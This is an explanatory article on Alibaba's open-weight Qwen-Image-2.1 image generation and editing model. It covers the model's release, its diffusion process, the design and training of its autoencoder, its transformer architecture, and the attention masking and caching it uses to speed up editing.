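# Qwen-Image-2.1: Alibaba's open-weight model for generating and editing images

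## What Alibaba released, and how such models make images

Qwen-Image-2.1 is an image model from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It makes pictures from written descriptions and edits pictures that a user supplies. Qwen announced it on 20 September 2026, according to *沐曦股份完成对Qwen-Image-2.1模型的适配*, a brief item from the Chinese business news site 钛媒体. The item is mainly about MetaX, a Chinese chip designer, which announced right after the release that it had adapted the model.

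Alibaba released the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites that host AI models, and Alibaba put a technical report on GitHub. *拿下开源生图第一，千问Qwen-Image-2.1把生图卷出新高度* (2026), the launch-day article from the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心 (Synced), reported these details and called the release open source. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) also called it open source. "Open-weight" is more exact, since commercial users need a separate licence from Alibaba, as gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models* (2026) pointed out.

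The same model generates and edits images at 2K resolution (around 2,000 pixels a side) in various proportions. It can change selected areas of a picture and combine up to ten reference images, which are input pictures whose subject, object or style the output should use. If the user requests it in the prompt, the model can also make an image with a transparent background, which a designer can lay over other material without cutting anything out first.

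Most of the attention went to a comparison with Google's Nano Banana 2.0. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the developers ranked their model higher on an internal benchmark. The lead is less than half a point, and the benchmark covers only generation from text, so the claim does not extend to editing. The comparison made news because the model is small enough, at 7 billion parameters (or weights), to run on a consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 3090.

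That figure of 7 billion parameters covers only the visual generation component, according to TechNode and 机器之心. Unsloth, a company that repackages open-weight models, offers a compressed copy for home use, *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*. It says the file contains only the denoiser, and that users also need an autoencoder and a text encoder from the Qwen3-VL family. In the predecessor, Qwen-Image-2.0, the encoder was larger than the generator, with 8 billion parameters to the generator's 7 billion, according to the page *Qwen-Image-2.0* on the AI community site lablab.ai.

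### From prompt to picture

Qwen-Image-2.1 is a latent diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. "Latent" means the model works on a compressed array of numbers instead of pixels. It consists of a text encoder, a generator and an autoencoder.

The text encoder comes first. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the encoder turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. The word "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank account". The generator receives only these vectors, so if the vectors for "a red cup on a blue book" don't record which object is red, it has no other source for that information.

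Next, the computer fills a latent with random numbers. It could fill a grid of pixels instead, but that would take much more computation, since a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels contains about 4.2 million of them, each with three colour values. One half of an autoencoder compresses pictures into latents, and the other half turns latents back into pictures. If it shrank each side sixteenfold, for example, the generator would have a grid of 128 by 128 positions to fill, or 16,384 in all. A number called the seed fixes the random start, so repeating a run with the same seed and settings gives the same picture, while changing the seed gives a different picture for the same prompt. Qwen's sample code for the first Qwen-Image sets the seed to 42.

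Then the generator removes the noise. To see how, it helps to begin with its training. In a common formulation, which researchers call flow matching, developers take the latent z of a real picture, draw random noise ε of the same shape, and mix the two:

zₜ = (1 − t)·z + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the vectors of the picture's caption. From these it has to predict v = ε − z, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. Generation follows that direction backwards. Starting at t = 1, the program asks the network for its prediction and takes a short step of length Δ the opposite way:

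zₜ₋Δ = zₜ − Δ·v

It repeats this until t reaches 0. Each round is one denoising step. Qwen-Image-2.1 takes forty steps by default, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). If all forty were the same length, Δ would be 1/40.

The model goes from noise to picture in several steps because a single jump would produce a blur. At t = 1 the latent holds no trace of a picture, and countless pictures would suit "a cat on a sofa". A network trained to minimise average squared error will predict something close to the average of them all, which is blurry. A short step towards that average still determines part of the picture, such as roughly where the cat lies, so the next prediction averages over fewer pictures and is sharper. Coarse layout therefore tends to appear in the early steps and fine texture in the late ones. Simply cutting the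 number of steps usually loses detail, so a fast version such as the eight-step Turbo model needs extra training.

The generator is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. It treats the latent as a sequence of tokens too, one for each small patch of the image. Its central operation is attention, which lets tokens exchange information. For every token, the transformer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and gives the token the weighted average of the other tokens' values. This way, the word "red" can affect the patches where the cup is taking shape, and one eye in a portrait can match the other.

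Attention is also why the compression matters so much. If every token attends to every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. The 16,384 positions in the example above make about 268 million pairs. One token per pixel would make about 17.6 trillion, and the transformer would have to compute them all in every layer at every denoising step.

One more device, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the generator runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt or a "negative" one that lists unwanted features. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution, and the program exaggerates it:

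v = v(empty) + s·[v(prompt) − v(empty)]

With s = 1 the result is just the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and with s = 4 the prompt counts four times as much. Too high a value tends to produce garish colours and pictures that all look alike. The price is computing time. Qwen's sample code for the first Qwen-Image uses fifty steps, s = 4 and a single blank space as the negative prompt, which comes to a hundred passes through a generator of 20 billion parameters for one image. (Those settings belong to the model of August 2025 and not to 2.1.)

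After the last step the autoencoder turns the finished latent into pixels. This happens only once, so it adds little to the total.

### What changes when the model edits

An editing model needs one more input, the picture to edit. In Qwen's sample code for the 2025 models, a programmer generates an image by passing a prompt, a width and a height. To edit an image with Qwen-Image-Edit, the programmer passes an image file and an instruction, such as to turn a rabbit purple and add a flash-lit background. A later version accepts a list of images, and its example puts two bears from separate pictures face to face in a park. The code for both generating and editing also sets the seed, the number of denoising steps and the guidance.

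The model uses the source picture as additional context. It still builds the new image from noise, but the new image's tokens can draw on the source as well as the instruction. According to 机器之心, the reference images and the instruction stay fixed in Qwen-Image-2.1 while the target image changes from step to step.

The generator therefore redraws the parts of the source image that should stay the same, rather than copying them. A face the user wanted to keep may come out as a slightly different person's, or a label may lose a letter. Much of Qwen's work on editing has gone into this problem. Its notes on the September 2025 version list better preservation of faces, products and text. For the successor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, Qwen lists less "image drift" (unwanted change in the parts that should stay the same) and more consistent characters.

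Alibaba's 2025 models split generation and editing between them, which is inconvenient for designers, who go back and forth between making images and correcting them. 机器之心 gives the example of product images, where someone has to cut out a figure, change some wording and move the goods around without altering the shape of the bottle or the text on its packaging. A promotion may also change its name after the artwork is done, or a client may want a mascot to look more relaxed but still be recognisable. With separate models, the user has to load a second generator to make these corrections. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, two 20-billion-parameter generators take up about 80 gigabytes, while a single 7-billion-parameter generator takes up 14, not counting text encoders.

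There is also a technical case for combining generation and editing in one model. Drawing legible letters on a new poster and correcting a word on an old one require much the same ability, and a shared network needs to learn it only once. The two were merged in Qwen-Image-2.0, and the Qwen team said that joining the separate development paths took months, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy*. However, a small network that does both must divide its capacity between them, and a specialist of the same size might edit better. Text-to-image benchmarks can't show whether it would, because they don't test editing.

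### The Qwen-Image series

The series began on 4 August 2025 with Qwen-Image, which Qwen described as a 20-billion-parameter model that was particularly good at rendering text, including Chinese. Willison, a programmer who tried the model for his blog, added in an update that Qwen also had an editing version but had not yet released it. Qwen released the editing version two weeks later. In September it released what it called a "monthly iteration", with the year and month, 2509, in the name.

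| Model | Release | Generator's parameters | Task | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 4 August 2025 | 20 billion | Text to image | Yes |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 18 August 2025 | 20 billion | Editing a single image | Yes |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 22 September 2025 | 20 billion | Editing, at its best with one to three images | Yes |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | Late 2025 | 20 billion | Editing, with better consistency | Yes |
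| Qwen-Image-Layered | December 2025 | 20 billion | Splitting an image into transparent layers | Yes |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | December 2025 | 20 billion | Text to image | Yes |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 10 February 2026 | 7 billion | Generation and editing | Not at launch |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | July 2026 | – | Image generation | – |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 20 September 2026 | 7 billion | Generation and editing, including transparent images | Yes |
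| Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo | October 2026 | 7 billion | Generation and editing in eight steps | Yes |

*A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.*

The 2025 models were specialized. ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image Family*, an overview for users of a popular image-generation program, sorts them into base, edit and layered variants. Qwen-Image-2.0 replaced them with a single model about a third of the size. Alibaba did not release its weights at launch, though The Decoder reported that the community expected them soon. Three months later, on 11 May 2026, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* appeared on Hugging Face, where one reader was still asking whether the model would ever be open and another put the chances at 50/50.

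Qwen-Image-2.1 matters to people outside Alibaba mainly because the released weights let them download a generator of the new, smaller kind, with editing built in, and run it themselves. Much of the published technical detail on the 7-billion-parameter design comes from the May report, but that report describes 2.0 and may not apply to 2.1.

Qwen-Image-2.1 came out about two months after Qwen-Image-3.0, so a higher version number does not mean a newer model. Its name and size group it with Qwen-Image-2.0. Comparing 2.1 with a Google model therefore does not test Alibaba's highest-numbered image model.

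Turbo followed within three weeks. gen-ai.news described it on 9 October 2026 as a faster version with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture, and Qwen offers its weights under the same research licence. *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台* (杨, 2026) reported that two days later Alibaba opened paid access to Turbo and a version named Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro on its own servers, so developers can use them without running a model themselves. 杨 mentions downloadable weights only for Turbo.

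## How text and pictures are encoded for the model

The generator receives the prompt through Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (a chatbot-style network that accepts images as well as text), and receives pictures through the autoencoder. Alibaba's fullest account of both encoders is the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, which covers the model's predecessor.

### The prompt and the source picture

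In 2.0, the encoder, Qwen3-VL, is frozen, meaning its weights stay the same while the generator learns. Alibaba built Qwen3-VL to understand text and images, not to draw, so the generator has to learn to use whatever vectors the encoder produces. Freezing the encoder preserves what it learned from a much wider range of material than captioned pictures, but also prevents it from adapting to drawing. For example, a token often covers a whole word, so the generator must work out the word's spelling from its vector to letter a shop sign correctly. Prompts for 2.0 can run to about 1,000 tokens, enough for the full wording of a slide or poster.

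If the user wants to edit a picture, Qwen3-VL receives the picture x along with the instruction y and turns them into two sets of vectors, h_x and h_y. The program then discards h_x and puts the picture's latent, E_x, in its place:

h = Concat(E_x, h_y)

"Concat" means joining end to end, so h is one sequence containing the picture's latent and the text vectors. The generator works on this sequence.

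The 2.0 report gives no reason for the swap, but a likely one is that a vision-language model can answer questions about a photo of a bottle with a green label without registering the exact curve of the glass, while an editing model needs that curve to redraw the bottle. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which presents the family of autoencoders that 2.0's belongs to, measures how much detail is lost by two rival autoencoders that use image-recognition networks as encoders. After these two had encoded and decoded pages of dense text, text-recognition software recovered almost nothing, with scores below 5%. One of Qwen's own autoencoders scored 92% with a twelfth as many numbers per position.

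Latents also have the advantage of being in the same format as the output, so the generator can carry a patch of the source over to the new picture without converting it.

Alibaba's earlier editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, fed the source picture into both Qwen2.5-VL, for control over meaning, and the autoencoder, for control over appearance. The formula for 2.0 leaves out the picture features from the vision-language model. Some of their content probably survives in h_y, because each token in a language model of this type can draw on everything before it. If the picture comes before the instruction, the vectors for "make the hat blue" depend on the hat in the picture.

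### Sixteenfold compression

The autoencoder in 2.0 shrinks each side of a picture sixteenfold and describes each position in the resulting grid with 64 numbers, or channels. A picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels becomes a latent of 128 × 128 × 64. The first Qwen-Image shrinks each side only eightfold and has 16 channels, so its latent for the same picture is 256 × 256 × 16. Both latents hold 1,048,576 values, one for every twelve colour values in the picture, but the newer design packs them into a quarter as many positions.

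Fewer positions should mean fewer tokens and much cheaper attention. Whether they do depends on the patch size p, since a transformer can bundle a square of p × p latent positions into one token. For a picture of H by W pixels and a compression factor f, the number of tokens is

L = H·W / (f·p)²

Zhang and colleagues give the formula as HW/f², which assumes a patch size of 1. The first Qwen-Image has a patch size of 2, according to Modular's *pipelines.architectures.qwen_image*, the documentation of a company that makes software for running AI models. The patch size of 2.0 is unconfirmed, and it makes a large difference:

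| Design | Compression | Patch size | Tokens at 2,048 × 2,048 | Values per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 8-fold | 2 | 16,384 | 64 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, if p = 1 | 16-fold | 1 | 16,384 | 64 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, if p = 2 | 16-fold | 2 | 4,096 | 256 |

The new model would have a quarter of the first Qwen-Image's tokens and a sixteenth of its attention pairs if the patch size is 2, but the same number of both if it is 1. Any gain in speed would then have to come from elsewhere, such as the smaller generator. The patch size may be 1, because Zhang and colleagues used 1 with sixteenfold compression when they trained test generators on various autoencoders. They used 2 with eightfold compression, which gives the same number of tokens.

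### Fidelity against ease of learning

Designers of autoencoders have to balance compression, fidelity and "diffusability", which is how easily a diffusion model can learn to generate the latents. Stronger compression loses fine detail unless the latent gets more channels. But then the diffusion model has to predict more numbers at each position, and if those numbers follow no simple pattern, it learns slowly and produces worse images.

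The test generators' scores show the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues trained the generators on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and scored their output by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones (lower is better). The generator trained with Qwen's sixteenfold, 64-channel autoencoder had an FID of 9.52. Doubling the channels to 128 made the autoencoder's reconstructions clearly more accurate but raised the FID to 10.29. One of the autoencoders with a recognition network as its encoder led to a better FID of 6.64 but reconstructed pictures poorly.

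How training organises the latent evidently matters a great deal too, not only the number of channels. The autoencoder of Stepvideo-T2V, a video model, also has sixteenfold compression and 64 channels, but its FID was 33.53.

### How Alibaba trained the autoencoder

Qwen-Image-2.0's autoencoder has residual shortcuts to preserve detail. The encoder shrinks a picture in stages, and each stage can lose fine edges. A shortcut carries information around each stage's layers without any trainable weights, by stacking the values of a block of neighbouring pixels as channels at a single position. The layers then only need to learn a correction to this rough copy.

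Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of a sixteenfold, 64-channel autoencoder: one without shortcuts, one with local shortcuts and one with a global shortcut from the pixels to the latent. The global shortcut sped up learning significantly, and they adopted it for the whole family. The autoencoder in 2.0 is an "intermediate variant" from the same line of work, so it may differ in details like this.

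The encoder has 79 million parameters and the decoder has 259 million. Zhang and colleagues, whose own family of autoencoders has the same imbalance, explain that a smaller encoder speeds up training by turning pictures into latents faster, and that a larger decoder restores more detail.

Three losses, or penalties to minimise, guide the training in 2.0:

L = L_recon + λ₁·L_perceptual + λ₂·L_align

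The λs set how much each penalty counts. The first penalty compares the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel. The second compares how a trained vision network responds to the two pictures, which is closer to how people judge likeness. The third, the semantic alignment loss, is meant to improve diffusability by giving the generator a pattern to learn. It pulls the latents towards the features of an image-recognition network, so that two patches of fur get related latents even if their pixels differ.

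For the wider family, Zhang and colleagues use features from a middle layer of DINOv2, a recognition network. At each position i they compare the latent zᵢ with the DINOv2 feature fᵢ, after a trainable matrix W has brought the two to the same length:

penalty = max(0, 1 − cos(W·zᵢ, fᵢ) − m)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and the margin m is how far it can fall below 1 without a penalty. If the cosine is 0.7, the penalty is 0.2 with a margin of 0.1 and zero with a margin of 0.4. A second term does the same for pairs of positions, so that regions with similar DINOv2 features also have similar latents.

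In 2.0, as in the wider family, Alibaba relaxes the alignment as training goes on. Strong alignment at the start organises the latent, but keeping it that strong would have left less room for the pixel detail that recognition networks discard.

Alibaba also left out the adversarial loss, a common part of autoencoder training. It involves training a second network to tell reconstructions from originals, while the autoencoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. This usually sharpens the result but can make training unstable. The Qwen team found it largely redundant at large scale and removed it from 2.0. Zhang and colleagues also dropped the KL loss, another standard term, which pushes latents towards a bell curve. The KL loss limits what the latents can hold, and it conflicted with the alignment because DINOv2's features don't necessarily follow a bell curve.

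Small text needed its own training data. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Alibaba used documents, slides and posters, along with synthetic paragraphs in alphabetic and logographic scripts. Zhang and colleagues rendered characters at sizes from 5 to 20 pixels and placed them on ordinary pictures, because autoencoders trained only on plain backgrounds did badly on real images.

### How much detail survives

To test an autoencoder by itself, researchers encode a picture, decode it straight away and compare the result with the original. The generator plays no part. The 2.0 report uses two standard measures. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) depends on the mean squared error (MSE) of the pixel values, which here run from 0 to 255:

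PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and higher is better. A PSNR of 33.42 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 on the 255-point scale. A rise of 10 decibels cuts the squared error to a tenth.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows of the two pictures by their average brightness μ, their variance σ² and their covariance σ₁₂:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

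The small constants c and d prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. Blurring one of them lowers the score because it reduces that picture's variance and makes the two patterns of light and dark match less closely.

The 2.0 report gives these results for pictures of 256 by 256 pixels:

| Autoencoder | Compression, channels | ImageNet PSNR | ImageNet SSIM | Dense-text PSNR | Dense-text SSIM |
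|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 8-fold, 16 | 33.42 | 0.9159 | 36.63 | 0.9839 |
| HunyuanVideo | 8-fold, 16 | 33.21 | 0.9143 | 32.83 | 0.9773 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 8-fold, 16 | 32.84 | 0.9155 | 32.65 | 0.9792 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 16-fold, 32 | 31.08 | 0.8655 | 29.23 | 0.9521 |
| Wan2.2 | 16-fold, 48 | 31.30 | 0.8784 | 28.19 | 0.9508 |
| Stepvideo-T2V | 16-fold, 64 | 31.54 | 0.8973 | 29.62 | 0.9641 |
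| **Qwen-Image-2.0** | 16-fold, 64 | 33.42 | 0.9225 | 32.81 | 0.9795 |

On photos, 2.0 equals the first Qwen-Image in PSNR and slightly exceeds it in SSIM. On dense text, its PSNR is 32.81 decibels, down from 36.63 for the first Qwen-Image, which means its squared error is about 2.4 times as large. It still matches the other eightfold designs and beats the sixteenfold ones by at least 3 decibels.

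The lead over sixteenfold rivals depends on which ones the table includes. It omits FLUX.2-dev, which has 128 channels and which Zhang and colleagues measured at 34.34 on ImageNet, above Qwen-Image-2.0's score.

The drop on text is also less certain than it looks. The dense-text collection in the 2.0 report is Alibaba's own, and a different test put the two designs in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of about 3,000 document images, on which their sixteenfold, 64-channel autoencoder reached a PSNR of 26.00 and the first Qwen-Image 24.94. (Their autoencoder is a sibling of the one in 2.0 and scores a little lower on ImageNet, at 32.72.)

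PSNR is a poor guide to legibility. If "orange" turns into "orango", the PSNR falls by less than half a decibel, even though the word is wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran text-recognition software on both the original and the reconstruction and counted the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They divided this count by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1, so "orango" would score about 0.83. On this measure their autoencoder scored 0.924, compared with 0.907 for the first Qwen-Image and 0.955 for FLUX.1-dev.

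These losses limit the quality of the finished picture, since the generator can't produce lettering finer than the decoder can draw. The problem appears in characters only a few pixels high, not in large headlines. The losses also affect editing, because an unchanged area would come back slightly altered even if the generator reproduced its latent perfectly.

### What carries over to Qwen-Image-2.1

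Qwen-Image-2.1 uses Qwen3-VL, as 2.0 did, and Unsloth's guide to running 2.1 lists the same 8-billion-parameter version. The patch size and the autoencoder's compression, channels and losses are unconfirmed for 2.1.

Unsloth recommends picture widths and heights divisible by 32. Either 16-fold compression with a patch size of 2 or 32-fold compression with a patch size of 1 would explain that number, and Alibaba's autoencoder family includes 32-fold versions. The recommendation could also be stricter than the model requires.

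The autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues describe take pictures with three colour channels. Diffusers, a widely used software library for running image models, added support for 2.1 on 6 October 2026, and the release notes on Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) list native RGBA output, which has a fourth channel for opacity. Alibaba must have modified the autoencoder or produced the opacity channel another way, so 2.0's reconstruction scores are only a rough guide to 2.1.

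## The 7-billion-parameter transformer and its attention scheme

The generator in Qwen-Image-2.1 is a diffusion transformer (a transformer trained to remove noise) with 32 layers. Each layer combines attention with a small feed-forward network (MLP), which processes every token separately.

The generator alone has 7 billion parameters, and the text encoder and autoencoder bring the total for 2.1 to about 15 billion. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists 20 billion parameters for the first Qwen-Image's generator, 7 billion for its text encoder and 127 million for its autoencoder, or about 27 billion in all. Unsloth's version of the 2.1 generator, which stores most parameters in one byte each, takes up 7.12 gigabytes, which is consistent with 7 billion parameters.

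### One set of weights for text and pictures

The first Qwen-Image has 60 dual-stream layers, according to Modular. In a dual-stream layer, separate weights process text and image tokens, which interact only in the attention step. The layers in 2.1 are single-stream, so the same weights process both kinds of token.

Separate weights for text and images make some sense, because the text vectors come from a language model and the latents from an autoencoder, and the two have little in common. But they are also wasteful, since with 500 text tokens and 4,096 image tokens, half of the weights would serve 11% of the tokens. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes another small model for generation and editing, whose developers tried a hybrid of the two designs and settled on single-stream layers.

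A rough count shows where the first Qwen-Image's 20 billion parameters are. Each token is a vector of 3,072 numbers. In each stream of each layer, attention needs four matrices of 3,072 by 3,072, and the MLP needs as many parameters as eight such matrices. Modulation, which adjusts the layer to the current noise level, usually takes six more:

60 layers × 2 streams × (4 + 8 + 6) × 3,072² ≈ 20.4 billion

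Each token uses only some of these parameters, because it passes through one stream and the program computes the modulation once per denoising step, not per token. About 6.8 billion parameters, or 60 × (4 + 8) × 3,072², therefore act on each token. In 2.1, the number is at most 7 billion.

The new generator has about a third of the parameters but does roughly the same amount of work per token, so its smaller size mainly saves memory. Attention may also take somewhat less time, since 2.1 compares tokens with each other in 32 layers instead of 60, but a large gain in speed would have to come from processing fewer tokens or making fewer passes.

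It is unclear whether Qwen-Image-2.0 was already single-stream. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* calls its generator a multimodal diffusion transformer, the name Alibaba gave to the dual-stream design, but it also describes a "unified stream" of text and image tokens in a shared backbone.

### Keeping the training stable

Training one network on text and images together can go wrong if some of its internal values grow too large. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Alibaba documents three measures against this and a shared system of positions for text and images.

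The first measure is a simpler form of modulation. A generator has to behave differently at different noise levels. In many diffusion transformers, the time step t therefore determines a scale α and a shift β, which each layer applies to its tokens: h′ = αh + β. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, both t and the prompt affect these values in every layer, as *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains. Qwen-Image-2.0 drops the shift:

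h′ = αh

Without β, modulation can strengthen or weaken a feature that a token already has, but it can't add the same amount to every token, so a feature that is zero stays zero. Dropping β also removes the parameters that would compute it.

The second measure is SwiGLU, a type of MLP with a gate. It computes two linear functions of the input, Φ₁ and Φ₂, and multiplies them together after passing the second through a curve called SiLU:

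h = Φ₁(x) ⊗ SiLU(Φ₂(x)), where SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying the two vectors number by number. If Φ₁ is 3 and Φ₂ is 2 for some feature, the gate is about 1.76 and the result is 5.3. If Φ₂ is −4 instead, the gate is about −0.07 and the result is only about −0.2. The Qwen team added SwiGLU because it had observed that joint training can produce very large activations, which saturate neurons too early, so that further training hardly changes their output. The team doesn't support this choice by comparing two versions of the model, and SwiGLU puts no upper limit on activations. SwiGLU is also commonly chosen for other reasons. For example, *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* adopted it as current mainstream practice.

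The third measure, query-key normalisation, does impose a limit. In attention, the match between a query and a key is a score, and scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the queries and keys both grow tenfold, the scores become 200 and 100, and the first token gets practically all the weight. Small changes to the network then make no difference to the weights, so this part of it stops learning. Qwen-Image-2.0 prevents this by dividing each query and key by its root mean square:

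RMSNorm(q) = g ⊗ q / √(mean of q²)

Here g is a set of trainable scales. If every scale is 1 and each vector has 128 numbers, the size used in the first Qwen-Image, no score can exceed √128, or about 11.3, however large the original vectors were.

Attention by itself ignores order, so the network needs separate information about each token's position. Qwen-Image-2.0 keeps the MSRoPE method from the first Qwen-Image, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that the score of a pair reflects the distance between the two tokens. Each image token has a row and a column, counted from the centre of the picture, and the text tokens continue along the diagonal of the same grid. In a 128 by 128 grid, for example, rows and columns would run from −64 to 63, and the first text tokens would be at (64, 64) and (65, 65).

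Placing text along the diagonal of the two-dimensional grid avoids having to assign it to a row, which would make it look like part of the picture. Counting positions from the centre helps with changes in resolution, since a larger picture adds new positions at the edges and keeps the existing ones in the middle.

None of these four choices is confirmed for 2.1. According to Qwen's page for the Turbo version, the Diffusers library runs 2.1 with its own class, QwenImage21Pipeline, so the software treats it as a separate design from the earlier models. At least the modulation has probably changed, because 2.0's formula conflicts with how 2.1 saves computation.

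### Which tokens attend to which

Many diffusion transformers use fully bidirectional attention, in which every token attends to every other. Qwen-Image-2.1 restricts this with a scheme called mixed-granularity attention. The sequence consists of the context (the prompt and any reference images) and the output (the noisy latent). A mask blocks attention between certain pairs of tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights exactly zero.

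For text, the mask works token by token. Each text token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This is called causal masking. It is standard in chatbots and suits text because a sentence has an order.

A picture has no natural reading order, so the attention mask treats each image as a single chunk. All tokens of an image attend to each other and to earlier chunks, but not to later ones. If each patch could attend only to the patches before it, from left to right and top to bottom, the patch with a person's hat could not draw on the face below it. The output image comes last, so its tokens attend to everything.

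With two reference images and an instruction, the mask looks like this:

| Tokens of ↓ may attend to → | Image 1 | Image 2 | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | All | None | None | None |
| Image 2 | All | All | None | None |
| Instruction | All | All | Same and earlier tokens | None |
| Output | All | All | All | All |

The table assumes that the images come before the instruction, as in the formula for 2.0, but the order in 2.1 is unconfirmed. If the instruction came first, the images could attend to the instruction, but the instruction could not attend to the images.

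The last column matters most for speed. No token of the context attends to the output, whichever order the context has.

### Why the context needs computing only once

Only the output changes over the forty steps, so Qwen-Image-2.1 processes the prompt and reference images just once, in the first step, and stores their keys and values from every layer in a KV cache. In the remaining steps, only the output tokens go through the layers. The model computes new queries for these tokens and compares them with both the stored keys and the output tokens' own keys.

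This gives the right result only if the context would have come out the same at every step. Let cₗ be the context tokens as they enter layer l, and xₗ the output tokens. Under the mask, the layer computes

cₗ₊₁ = F(cₗ)
xₗ₊₁ = G(xₗ, cₗ, t)

The context entering the first layer is the same at every step. Because F depends only on the context, the first layer's output for the context is also the same at every step, and so is the output of each of the remaining 31 layers. The stored keys and values are therefore identical to those the model would have recomputed.

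This chain does not hold under fully bidirectional attention, because the context also draws on the output and the first line becomes cₗ₊₁ = F(cₗ, xₗ). The noise in the output changes at each step, so the context leaving the first layer also changes, and the old keys and values are wrong from the second layer on.

The time step t can also prevent exact caching of the context, even with the mask in place. If α depends on t and applies to all tokens, the context's representations change at every step, although the prompt and the pictures don't. To avoid this, 2.1 has to process the context independently of the current time step. It could leave the context unmodulated or always use the same value for it, such as t = 0, which would suit reference images because they contain no noise.

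Other models can also save work between steps, but only by approximation. They reuse results from an earlier step when the new ones would probably be similar. Diffusers supports several such methods, including MagCache, which Releasebot lists for the rival model FLUX.2. The cache in 2.1 does not rely on this approximation.

The cache doesn't depend on the noise, so a program could also reuse it for several pictures with different seeds, as long as the prompt and references stay the same. If the references come before the instruction, their part of the cache would still be valid after the user rewrites the instruction. It is unconfirmed whether any current software does either.

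### A worked example

The savings depend mostly on how much context there is. Suppose a user supplies ten reference images to put several people and products into one scene. The output and each reference image take up 4,096 tokens apiece (the count for a square 2K image in Qwen-Image-2.0, if that model's patch size is 2), the instruction takes up 500, and generation takes forty steps. Classifier-free guidance is off, as Unsloth recommends for running 2.1 in Diffusers, so each step takes one pass.

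The context has 10 × 4,096 + 500 = 41,460 tokens, and the whole sequence has 45,556. Without a cache, each layer processes all of them at every step:

40 × 45,556 = 1,822,240 tokens

With a cache, each layer processes the whole sequence once and then only the output:

45,556 + 39 × 4,096 = 205,300 tokens

The same calculation for smaller jobs gives much smaller savings:

| Input | Tokens without a cache | Tokens with a cache | Reduction |
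|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 183,840 | 164,340 | 1.1-fold |
| Prompt and one reference | 347,680 | 168,436 | 2.1-fold |
| Prompt and ten references | 1,822,240 | 205,300 | 8.9-fold |

The cache barely reduces the number of tokens processed when generating an image from text. It roughly halves the number for an ordinary edit and reduces it most for jobs with many references. The reduction is also smaller with fewer steps. Over eight steps, the job with ten references would require processing 364,448 tokens without the cache and 74,228 with it, a 4.9-fold reduction.

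These figures cover the work that each layer does on individual tokens. Attention needs a separate count because the output tokens still attend to the whole context at every step. In each step after the first, each layer compares 4,096 queries with 45,556 keys, or about 187 million pairs. Over all forty steps, the total is about 8.4 billion pairs per layer, including 1.1 billion in the first step. A fully bidirectional model without a cache would need 45,556² pairs per layer at every step, or 83 billion in total. Part of this tenfold reduction comes from the mask, which excludes nearly half of the pairs and would bring the total down to 45 billion even without a cache.

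The time saved would be less than these ratios suggest, since the program also runs the text encoder, encodes the references and decodes the result. Alibaba promises faster inference for 2.0 in general terms and attributes it to the architecture and training together. The speed-up from the cache in 2.1 is unconfirmed.

### What the savings might cost

One cost is memory. For every context token, the cache holds a key and a value in each of the 32 layers. If these are 3,072 numbers long, as in the first Qwen-Image, and each number takes up two bytes, the cache needs

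2 × 3,072 × 2 × 32 = 393,216 bytes per token

By this estimate, the cache takes 1.8 gigabytes for the job with one reference and 16.3 gigabytes for the job with ten, which is more than the generator's 14 gigabytes. The real figure could be quite different. For example, if 2.1's generator shared each key and value among seven queries, as the text encoder of the first Qwen-Image does, the cache for ten references would shrink to 2.3 gigabytes.

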